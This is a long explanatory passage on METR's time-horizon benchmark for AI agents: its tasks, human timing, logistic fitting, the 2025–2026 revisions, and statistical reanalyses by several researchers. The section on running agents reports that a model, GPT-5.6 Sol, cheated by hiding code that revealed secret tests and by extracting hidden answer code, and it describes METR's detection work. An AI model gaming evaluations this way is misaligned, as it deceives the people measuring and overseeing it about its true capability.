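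METR avoids the problem by reporting results for a specified set of tasks. It still chose one month as a threshold in its 2025 paper, partly because Ngo had written that a 1-month AGI could found startups and make scientific discoveries. METR acknowledges in the paper that a one-month horizon on software tasks is a narrower achievement.

### Why had AI not automated ten-minute jobs?

By May 2025, the best AI systems had a measured horizon of about an hour. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people were still writing their own. Ho suggested that people might be underusing AI, but he thought three limits of the systems themselves mattered more.

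He gave most weight to the choice of tasks. METR's tasks were mostly about software, but by some measures only about 35% of tasks in the American economy can be done remotely, and software is a smaller share. Horizons also varied widely among computer tasks. On OSWorld, the best system failed more than half the time on jobs far shorter than its measured horizon. By contrast, AI could quickly find information in texts that would take a person days to read.

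The horizon also depends on how reliable the system has to be. METR's one-hour figure was for a 50% success rate, and the horizon fell to about 15 minutes at 80%. In METR's fitted curve, the odds of success are roughly inversely proportional to the length of the task, so odds of 1 to 1 at 60 minutes become 4 to 1 at 15 minutes and 99 to 1 at about 36 seconds. The 36-second figure is an extrapolation, and METR considers its data too thin for such high success rates. A ten-minute task has odds of 6 to 1, so the system would fail about one time in seven even on the kind of work METR tested. The people METR paid to do the tasks while being timed also failed about half of the hour-long ones, though often for reasons such as boredom that had little to do with the task.

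Ho's remaining explanation is that models lack context. He went through emails he had received, including one about a possible job and others asking for feedback or following up on a conversation. A language model could write a plausible answer to any of them in seconds, but to write the right one, it would have to know what people had said in person, what the recipient wanted and how he liked to put things. Giving a model access to a calendar is easy, but recording everyone's conversations would raise privacy and security problems, and people would have to accept being recorded.

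Context also explains why automating every one-second task would not automate the whole economy, even though one could in principle divide all work into one-second pieces. Somebody would have to carry information from each piece to the next and work out which piece caused a failure. Ng made a related point when he told managers that quick judgments are usually part of larger processes.

Ho concluded that METR had not shown that AI could do most of what people do in an hour. He put more trust in METR's growth rate than in the level, but the growth rate may also depend on the kind of work. Thomas Kwa, the METR paper's first author, replied in a comment that the level and the growth rate both varied considerably between domains. Another commenter expected AI to improve more slowly on benchmarks that track economic value more closely. Kwa predicted that such benchmarks would be harder by a constant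 factor but that AI would improve on them at similar rates.

Suppose AI's horizon on everyday office tasks is a sixteenth of its horizon on software. If Kwa is right, office work lags by four doublings, which is 28 months at the seven-month doubling time in METR's 2025 paper. If the other commenter is right, the lag grows every year, and a forecast that applies the software trend to ordinary jobs will be increasingly too early.

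## METR's time horizon, 2025 to 2026

To measure a time horizon, METR collects tasks, times people on them, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve to each agent's results. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) set out this method in March 2025. METR has since changed the tasks twice but kept the basic method.

### The tasks

The first version used 170 tasks from three sets. The shortest were 66 Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. One is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password (the answer is "credentials.txt"). Another 97 tasks came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks). They cover software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and take a person from one minute to about 30 hours. The remaining seven came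 from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research problems that each count as eight hours.

| Human time | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
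| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics chip |

According to Kwa and colleagues, the easiest meaningful step of a real software project takes about ten minutes, and the shortest project that is economically valuable on its own takes about an hour. A horizon of a few seconds therefore reflects a model's knowledge more than its ability to do such work.

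A program scores every attempt. Some tasks have a sliding score, such as how much faster the code runs, and for these METR sets a pass mark that converts the score to success or failure. This matters most on RE-Bench, where the AI systems of early 2025 often made real progress but scored zero because they fell short of the human standard.

METR added the short SWAA tasks late in the project. Without them, it could measure only models from 2023 onwards, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail everything that takes a person more than a minute. Those few models gave a doubling time of about six months, or about three months using only models from 2024, and neither figure was reliable enough for forecasting. The SWAA tasks extended the record back to 2019. METR wrote them before seeing any AI attempt them, so it could not have selected tasks to make the trend look smooth.

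### Timing people

METR pays people, called baseliners, to do tasks while it times them. They are professionals with an average of about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they work in the same computer environment as the AI agents. METR records their screens and voices to catch cheating, such as the use of forbidden AI tools, and pays bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times.

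The first version drew on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits a scale of doublings because two hours is one doubling from both one hour and four. It also limits the influence of one very slow person.

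For 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR had no successful timed attempt, so researchers estimated the time, partly from similar tasks and from staff members' test runs. On RE-Bench, people were told to get the best result they could, so there was no natural finishing time. METR fixed the human time at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

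METR's own employees did the SWAA tasks, and the clock stopped as soon as they chose an answer. Human times below about one minute therefore come from different people and a different timing method than the longer times. AI success rates jump at the same point. The mismatch mainly affects the early part of the trend, because only the weakest models have horizons that short.

### Running the agents and checking for cheating

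A language model needs a scaffold, a program that passes it the task, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. METR first tries the agent, meaning the model and its scaffold, on a small set of practice tasks to remove failures unrelated to ability, then tests it on a separate, larger set. In the 2025 paper, each agent attempted each task about eight times, and METR now uses six attempts. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but breakdowns and reviews usually stretch the process to a week or two.

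Part of the review is a search for cheating, which METR (2026) defines as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. Other language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and METR's staff look for more. Several people then check the flagged runs before deciding whether to change a score.

Cheating became a serious problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run on the same scaffold, and found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the runs with cheating. Counting them as successes rewards the model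 for something other than the task, while counting them as failures may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. METR also suspects that the wording of its instructions affects how often a model cheats.

### From successes and failures to a horizon

For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest. Its formula is

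log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β · log₂(*t*)

where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time in minutes and the logarithm on the left is the natural one. The quantity *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success. Since log₂(1) is zero, α gives the logarithm of the odds on a one-minute task. Every doubling of the human time then lowers that logarithm by β, so a large β means a steep curve. The computer looks for the α and β that make the agent's actual record of successes and failures most likely.

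At a 50% chance of success, the odds are 1 and their natural logarithm is 0, so log₂(*t*) = α/β and the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At 80%, the odds are 4 and their natural logarithm is 1.386, so the 80% time horizon is 2^((α − 1.386)/β) minutes.

Many tasks are variations on one another. In one family, for example, the agent has to produce crosswords of different sizes, and an agent good at one will probably be good at the rest. METR therefore divides the weight of each task by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so that a family of four counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

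METR calculates the margin of error by resampling. It draws task families at random from its set, with repeats allowed, then does the same for tasks and attempts, and fits the curve again. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the estimates shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks happened to be in the set. Resampling doesn't test whether a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time is the right shape, and Fithian has doubts about that.

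### A worked example: GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. METR gave it a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong). The previous best figures were 1 hour 50 minutes and 20 minutes.

These two numbers determine the whole curve. The formula gives α − β · log₂(137) = 0 at 137 minutes and α − β · log₂(25) = 1.386 at 25 minutes. The two logarithms are about 7.10 and 4.64, so subtracting the first equation from the second gives β × 2.45 = 1.386. That makes β about 0.565 and α about 0.565 × 7.10, or 4.01.

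| Human time | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 30 hours | 11% |

The table shows that success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the human time multiplies the odds of success by about 0.57, so a system with a "two-hour horizon" should still complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks and fail about a third of one-hour tasks.

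A 50% success rate near the horizon can combine tasks the agent always solves, tasks it never solves, and tasks it solves only sometimes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would all succeed on only about one task in 64.

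Retrying a task with such a system therefore helps less than the 50% success rate suggests. If a user could run GPT-5 many times on each task and recognise a correct answer, the success rate would rise from a half to about two thirds, because GPT-5 always fails the rest. Those tasks take humans no longer than the ones it always solves, so some other property must explain the difference.

### The first trend, March 2025

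Kwa and colleagues applied the method to 13 leading models released between 2019 and early 2025. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. They plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 days.

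METR's researchers trusted the growth rate more than the horizon of any one model. Tasks that take humans the same time differ a great deal in how hard they are for AI, so a set with too many easy ones would exaggerate every model's horizon. If it exaggerates them all by the same factor, the growth rate stays the same. But if the long tasks are easier for their length than the short ones, the set would exaggerate newer models' horizons more than older ones', and the measured growth rate would be too high.

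The first paper showed hints of acceleration. The doubling time for 2024 models alone was 104 days, but there were too few of them to draw a firm conclusion. On the longer tasks, the doubling time from 2023 to 2025 was 191 days, close enough to 212 days that Kwa and colleagues saw no clear break in the trend.

METR also looked at how the agents failed. In a sample of 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, 12 failed because the agent repeated an action that had already failed. Only 2 of 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model from late 2024, failed this way. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early or submitting an answer without checking it, though the tasks o1 failed were also harder. An agent that notices a mistake and tries something else can get through many more steps than one that doesn't, even if it makes as many mistakes.

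### Version 1.1, January 2026

By the end of 2025, the best models were solving most of the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The confidence interval was wide, from under 2 hours to about 21 hours. Only 14 of the 170 tasks took people eight hours or more.

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1, with 228 tasks. It added 73 from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or agents could easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, a program from the UK AI Security Institute, but the move by itself changed the results only slightly.

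| Model | 50% horizon in minutes, version 1.0 | 50% horizon in minutes, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% although the model had not changed. The α and β calculated above describe GPT-5 only on the old tasks. METR's new estimates mostly stayed within the old margins of error, which were wide enough to include a 55% change. The extra tasks narrowed those margins most for the longest horizons, where the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

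The growth rate changed too. The old models' horizons went down and the new models' went up, so the line through them became steeper.

| Models released | Doubling time in days, version 1.0 | Doubling time in days, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The figures for the whole period match partly because METR never retested the models from before 2023 and used their old horizons in both columns. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from five and a half months in the old version to a little over four in the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it has no strict rule for choosing them. The doubling time therefore depends on which tasks METR includes as well as on how fast AI improves. But in both versions, progress since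 2024 has been about twice as fast as over the whole period.

### Running out of hard tasks

Version 1.1 was out of date almost immediately. In February 2026 METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, reported that the model's 50% horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had forecast that the best horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March she thought her software forecasts already looked much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

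An interval from 5.3 to 66 hours covers more than three and a half doublings, or about 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. It is so wide because the task set had too few tasks that were too hard for the agent, and METR needs plenty of these to locate the point where the agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. The set contained nothing longer than 30 hours and few tasks longer than eight, so results on shorter tasks largely determined where the curve crossed 50%.

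METR (2026) demonstrated the problem by changing the data in Opus 4.6's favour. A researcher counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, although the model had occasionally failed such tasks. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, yet its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so even a few flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%. Without those failures, the curve could be steeper and reach 50% sooner.

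A few of the longest tasks had just as much influence. When METR left out the tasks it had published, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from the RE-Bench problems, including one that Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 solved every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just very good at problems like those in RE-Bench.

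The human times are another source of error. METR estimates that about 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest times in the set are probably too long, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if the person timed on it was unusually slow or its estimate was unusually high. A rough correction for this lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR is very unsure of the size of this reduction and could not rule out anything from zero to 60%.

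METR also found a plain mistake in its fitting procedure, which had included regularization, a penalty on steep curves that made all the curves slightly too flat. On 3 March 2026 METR in effect removed the penalty, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Most of the other changes METR tried also lowered the newest models' 50% horizons, so the published figures for the best models of early 2026 were probably somewhat high. But even the 36% correction corresponds to less than three months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

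On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By then METR also listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon, and warned readers not to treat the chart as a full record of the most capable systems.

METR relied less on the horizon for some of its own assessments. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, using five difficult tasks over ten working days. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and it could not have learned that from a horizon estimate of above 16 hours.

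### The update of November 2026

METR's replacement, Time Horizon 2 (TH2), came out on 20 November 2026 and extended the scale to tasks that take a working week or more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented public models' test results on skills relevant to speeding up AI research. The post's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. METR tested research judgment separately, and the models did less well on it.

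Newsroom America reported that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. That is close to version 1.1's figure for models since 2023, but the March 2025 paper gave seven months. Part of the difference comes from changes in the tasks and in the years covered, so the two numbers alone don't show that progress has become nearly twice as fast since the paper came out.

Adding longer tasks solves the problem of saturation, but their human times are harder to check. In the 2025 data, only about half of the attempts at longer tasks gave METR a usable time. At that rate, getting one usable time for a 40-hour task would take about 80 hours of paid work, and getting three to average would take about 240. METR had already relied mostly on estimates for the longest tasks in version 1.1, and Newsroom America also describes the longer tasks in the new set by their estimated times.

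Random errors in such estimates partly cancel out, but an error shared across them does not. If researchers overestimate week-long tasks by more than they overestimate day-long ones, the newest models will appear to have improved more than they have, and the estimated doubling time will be too short. If experts forget how often long projects go wrong, their estimates for the longest tasks will be too low and the doubling time will be too long. To find out which error is more common, METR would have to pay people to finish some of the week-long tasks.

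### What a time horizon does not mean

A 12-hour horizon refers to a person's working time, not to how long an agent can run unattended. METR does not report agents' running times because they vary with the scaffold and with the company that runs the model.

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a system's time horizon doesn't show that it can do any intellectual work that takes a person that long. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so a system with a ten-hour horizon on software might have one of a few minutes, or even seconds, on something else. Results also vary between tasks within software. In the week of the November update, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real jobs from its own employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America.

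An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that AI can take over jobs with eight-hour days. The eight hours are how long the tasks take a person with little context, and most jobs are messier than METR's tasks. When METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of marking it automatically, the agents' results dropped substantially.

To estimate how much messiness affects agents' performance, Kwa and colleagues gave the longer tasks one point for each of 16 features, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate in real time. The tasks averaged 3.2 points and none scored more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On HCAST tasks, each extra point lowered the agents' success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict.

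Agents did worse on messier tasks but improved on them just as fast. Between early 2023 and early 2025, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier half and the cleaner half. This is some evidence that performance on messy work lags behind the trend by a fixed amount, but it is limited because even the messier half consisted of tasks that a program could mark and that were much tidier than an ordinary research project.

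## Reanalyses of the METR data: does human time predict difficulty for AI?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, so going from one minute to two should lower an agent's odds of success by the same factor as going from four hours to eight. In October 2026 Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, checked this assumption against METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It held fairly well over the range as a whole but failed for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes.

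### Measuring difficulty without a clock

Their method, item-response theory, comes from educational testing. Moss (2026) explains it in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* with the example of 200 students taking a 50-question mathematics exam. A student's percentage of correct answers depends on how hard the questions are. Item-response theory instead gives each student a number for ability and each question a number for difficulty. It estimates all 250 numbers together from which questions each student answered correctly, without needing to know how long anyone took. A question that even weak students answer correctly gets a low difficulty, and one that only the best students answer correctly gets a high one.

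In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability *p* of a correct answer follows

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β · θ

where α is the student's ability, θ is the question's difficulty and β is a constant shared by everyone. If β is 1, a student with an ability of 2 has even odds on a question of difficulty 2. The same student has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 1 and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 4.

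METR's formula is almost the same, with AI systems in place of students and tasks in place of questions, but METR sets θ equal to the logarithm of the human time instead of estimating it from the results. Nguyen and Fithian estimated a curve that converts human time into difficulty. The curve can rise steeply or stay level, but it cannot fall. In their fuller model, a task can also be harder or easier than would be predicted from its human time, and tasks from the same family tend to deviate in the same direction.

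### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

The resulting curve is close to METR's straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In METR's set, a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly harder for AI than one that takes two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

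For example, suppose an AI completes 51% of 2-minute tasks and 45% of 30-minute tasks, so its 50% horizon is a little over 2 minutes. A new version that does only 6 percentage points better at every length completes 51% of the 30-minute tasks, so its horizon is more than 30 minutes, over ten times as long as before.

Nguyen and Fithian found this pattern among real systems. They compared predicted success rates on tasks of seven lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. The difference between a system with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon was much smaller at every length than for other jumps on the chart.

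A flexible curve always fits the data it is fitted to at least as well as a straight line does, so they tested the models on tasks left out of the fitting. They split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every group. One of their measures was the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the AI succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, so lower is better. They used four measures in all, each with three ways of weighting the tasks, and both of their models predicted better than the straight line on all twelve combinations. The straight line did better than METR's published method on eleven of the twelve.

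The improvement came largely from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For most individual systems, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For the strongest systems, the curved and straight versions nearly coincide. The flat stretch therefore matters more for the history of AI progress up to 2024 than for the horizons METR measured in 2026.

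The reason the curve flattens is less clear. Noisy timings could hide a real rise in difficulty, but METR found no clear evidence that the noise varies with task length, and the curve rises elsewhere despite the noise. Nguyen and Fithian say that the difficulty of tasks in the flat part of the curve may be hard to predict, or that something other than human time may predict it better.

### What repeated attempts show

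METR runs each agent several times on the same task. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if success depended only on the task's length and the agent's overall ability, and each attempt were independent, about 60% of these sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. GPT-5 was typical in this respect on tasks that take people around two hours, always solving about a third of them and always failing another third.

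Part of the excess arises because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. But Nguyen and Fithian also had to account for agreement between attempts that a single difficulty number cannot explain. For example, an agent may know one programming library well and another badly, even if most agents find the two equally hard. A researcher therefore learns much less from eight attempts at one task than from one attempt at each of eight tasks.

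Moss's separate analysis gives a rough idea of how much tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty for AI. A sizable share were as hard as if they took humans 22 times longer than recorded. Moss treated the recorded times as exact, so some of this spread comes from errors in them.

### How much does human time explain?

Kwa and colleagues had supported the measure in 2025 by comparing each task's human time with the average success rate of AI systems on it. Human time accounted for 83% of the variation between tasks. This figure owes a lot to the very short tasks, which nearly every system solves. Without them it drops to 51%, and within a single set of tasks it is lower still:

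| Tasks in the 2025 data | Variation in AI success that human time explains |
|---|---|
| All three sets | 83% |
| HCAST and RE-Bench | 51% |
| HCAST alone | 48% |
| SWAA alone | 27% |
| RE-Bench alone | 1% |

The drop is partly to be expected, because human time predicts less when it varies less. Age, for example, predicts height very well among children from 3 to 15 but poorly within one school class, where ages are similar. The RE-Bench problems all count as about eight hours, so human time can't explain why some are harder than others. Moreover, the average success rate falls by about 7 percentage points per doubling of human time whether or not the shortest tasks are included. Human time helps distinguish a five-minute task from a five-hour one, but it is a weak guide to which of two one-hour tasks an AI will solve.

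Removing the 21 HCAST tasks with estimated times lowers the figure for HCAST from 48% to 41%. As Cotra notes, long tasks more often have estimated times, so removing the estimated ones also narrows the range of task lengths. The drop therefore does not necessarily mean that estimates are better than measured times.

### Five questions about validity

A measure has validity if it measures what people take it to measure. For a time horizon, or any other score that expresses AI ability in a familiar unit, Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions:

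1. Do the tasks represent the real work that people have in mind?
2. Are one number for difficulty and one for ability enough to describe who succeeds at what?
3. Does the unit mean the same thing for every task, and have researchers measured it well?
4. Does the unit predict which tasks an AI will complete?
5. Does an equal step in the unit mean an equal step in difficulty everywhere on the scale?

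They tested only prediction and equal steps. They assumed that the tasks were representative, that two numbers were enough, and that the human times were meaningful and accurate. Their own count of unanimous attempts casts some doubt on whether two numbers are enough, and most other critics of METR have attacked the assumptions about the tasks or the human times.

To judge whether human time predicts difficulty for AI, they compared how steeply difficulty rises with human time and how widely tasks of the same length scatter around the curve. By this test, human time predicts difficulty across METR's software tasks as a whole, but not between 2 and 30 minutes, where the curve is flat. Because of this flat stretch, equal steps in human time don't correspond to equal steps in difficulty. Human time predicts AI success much less well in some other kinds of work.

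Other measures of AI share this last weakness. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" or "this model was a big leap" require a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Lewis says no measure of AI capability has this property, so true capability could be growing quite differently from the measures researchers plot. This includes measures based on human time, because equal increases in time need not be equal increases in difficulty.

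### The same chart without minutes

Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each AI a unitless ability score, the α in the formula. They stretched and shifted these scores to fit METR's published time horizons as closely as possible. The two series were almost identical, with the scores accounting for 99.6% of the variation in the horizons on a logarithmic scale. The scores matched METR's horizons visibly better than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did.

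This seems odd at first, since METR calculates its values from human times and an ability score is not a time. The model that estimates the scores does, however, use human times to help place each task. The result arises because METR's formula converts ability into minutes along a straight line. Over the whole set of tasks, the line is close enough to the true curve to rank and space the systems correctly, but for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes it gives the wrong times. METR's chart is therefore good evidence of how fast ability on these tasks has grown, but weaker evidence that a system with a published horizon of ten minutes will complete half of all ten-minute tasks.

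An even simpler calculation supports this reading. It roughly reproduces METR's trend from the overall percentage of tasks each system completed, without using which tasks those were, by assuming that success falls with task length at the same rate for every system. METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly over doublings of human time, so a system that completes a larger share of them will nearly always get a longer horizon. The human times add little to the ranking of systems, but they give the scores a meaning outside the test, and that meaning depends on the times being accurate.

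### Errors in the human times

METR has no usable timing for 29% of the 228 tasks, usually because too few people succeeded or nobody tried, so it relies on an expert's estimate for those. METR's formula treats all the times as exact, whether they come from an estimate, one person's attempt or the average of several.

ErnestScribbler examined the effect of this in a reanalysis posted on LessWrong on 29 November 2026. It carried the uncertainty in each human time through to the horizons and the doubling time:

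| Change to METR's analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Allow for uncertainty in the human times | Margins of error on horizons widen by 14% |
| Count failed human attempts as evidence | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the typical difference between workers | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
| Any of the variations tried | Doubling time changes by less than 10% |

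Counting failed attempts raises the horizons because a person who gives up after eight hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. The task's estimated length increases, and so does the horizon of an AI that completes it. METR leaves these attempts out because people often fail for reasons unrelated to the task, so the best value probably lies between the horizons with and without them. At a doubling time of 131 days, a rise of 28–47% is equivalent to about two months of progress. The systematic error matters more, because a factor of 2.3 is equivalent to about five months.

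METR may have had stronger baseliners on the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time itself. ErnestScribbler could not test this without data that METR has not released. Suppose ordinary engineers did the one-hour tasks, and engineers who work twice as fast did the tasks recorded as ten hours. Those ten-hour tasks would have taken the ordinary engineers 20 hours. A horizon that seems to have grown from 1 hour to 10 would actually have grown from 1 hour to 20. That is 4.3 doublings instead of 3.3, so the true doubling time would be 23% shorter than the measured one.

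This could happen even if METR did not assign people this way on purpose, because it averages only successful attempts. If only the best engineers finish the hardest tasks, only their times count, which would make AI progress look slower than it is. Random error has the opposite effect, because the longest recorded times tend to be too long.

In a March 2026 note for METR, the statistician Alexander Barry tried to measure that effect. The errors in the recorded times can't be removed, so he added more error of the same kind, watched how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to what they would be with no error. This gave him his rough correction of 36% for Claude Opus 4.6. The method is fragile because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. A cruder check counted every task longer than eight hours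 as exactly eight hours. This lowered recent systems' horizons by only 10–15%, so a few tasks with wildly overestimated times cannot explain the long horizons.

### A few tasks decide the result

In 2025 the best systems' horizons rose from about one hour to nearly five, but METR's original set had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours and none of the six that took two to four. The fitted curve had to fall steeply to account for those six failures, which put the system's 50% horizon at 59 minutes even though it completed most of the one-to-two-hour tasks.

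Most of the six were cybersecurity contests, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Developers may have held back on training these skills because they are dangerous, in which case the failures reflect that choice more than the length of the tasks. With so few tasks, one or two more successes can noticeably raise a system's horizon.

This also makes the measure easy to influence. METR has published short descriptions of the HCAST tasks, and many of the one-to-four-hour tasks involve cybersecurity or training machine-learning models. A company could pay contractors to write practice problems on the same subjects without seeing METR's tasks. It could do this without intending to affect METR's results, since coding and machine-learning skills are valuable to AI companies anyway. The resulting horizon would fairly measure ability on such problems but exaggerate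 ability on software work that companies train for less.

Barry found that most systems' 50% horizons differed by only 5–10% between the private tasks and the full set, apart from the large drop for Opus 4.6. This is some evidence that most systems hadn't memorised the answers. The comparison is little help in detecting training on similar subjects, which would improve performance on private and published tasks alike.

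### Which curve to fit

Barry also replaced METR's S-shaped curve with about ten alternatives. One capped an AI's chance of success at 99.5%, to allow for occasional slips on trivial tasks. Others had no fixed formula and followed the average success rate at each task length. For Opus 4.6, the highest and lowest reasonable results differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%, and by less for most other systems. These ranges fit within METR's published margins of error. A curve with the same steepness for every AI best predicted results on unseen task families, and Nguyen and Fithian then used it as their standard of comparison.

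The 80% horizon is much less certain. Moss pointed out that it could refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a random task of that length. Very hard tasks lower the random-task figure by more than very easy ones raise it. For one of the best systems of late 2025, Moss's model gave about 110 minutes for an average task and 5 minutes for a random one. METR had published 42 minutes.

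Moss first argued that METR had measured the average-task version and so overstated what AI could reliably do. Kwa and Barry replied that METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, including the hard ones, so the result is closer to the random-task version. Moss accepted that the original description was wrong, but not that METR's figure was the random-task version. Barry's own model, which handled tasks with estimated times separately, gave recent systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Statisticians using largely the same data have produced estimates ranging from an eighth of the published figure to double it.

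Barry concluded that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve, and so does the fact that human time is "a very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for AI.

### Is the slope more reliable than the level?

METR's main reply to such criticism is that the growth rate matters more than any one system's horizon. Making this case for METR in January 2026, Kwa said he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it makes no difference to the trend whether GPT-2's was half a second or three seconds. Even errors that grow with task length should have little effect on the trend, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest.

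The arithmetic supports him on the long-run trend. A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings. If METR had overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, one of those doublings would be an error, and the true doubling time would be about 8% longer than the measured one. The independent reanalyses are consistent with this. ErnestScribbler's doubling times barely changed, and Moss, using a different model, found a doubling time of 4.3 months, the same as METR's figure for systems released since 2023.

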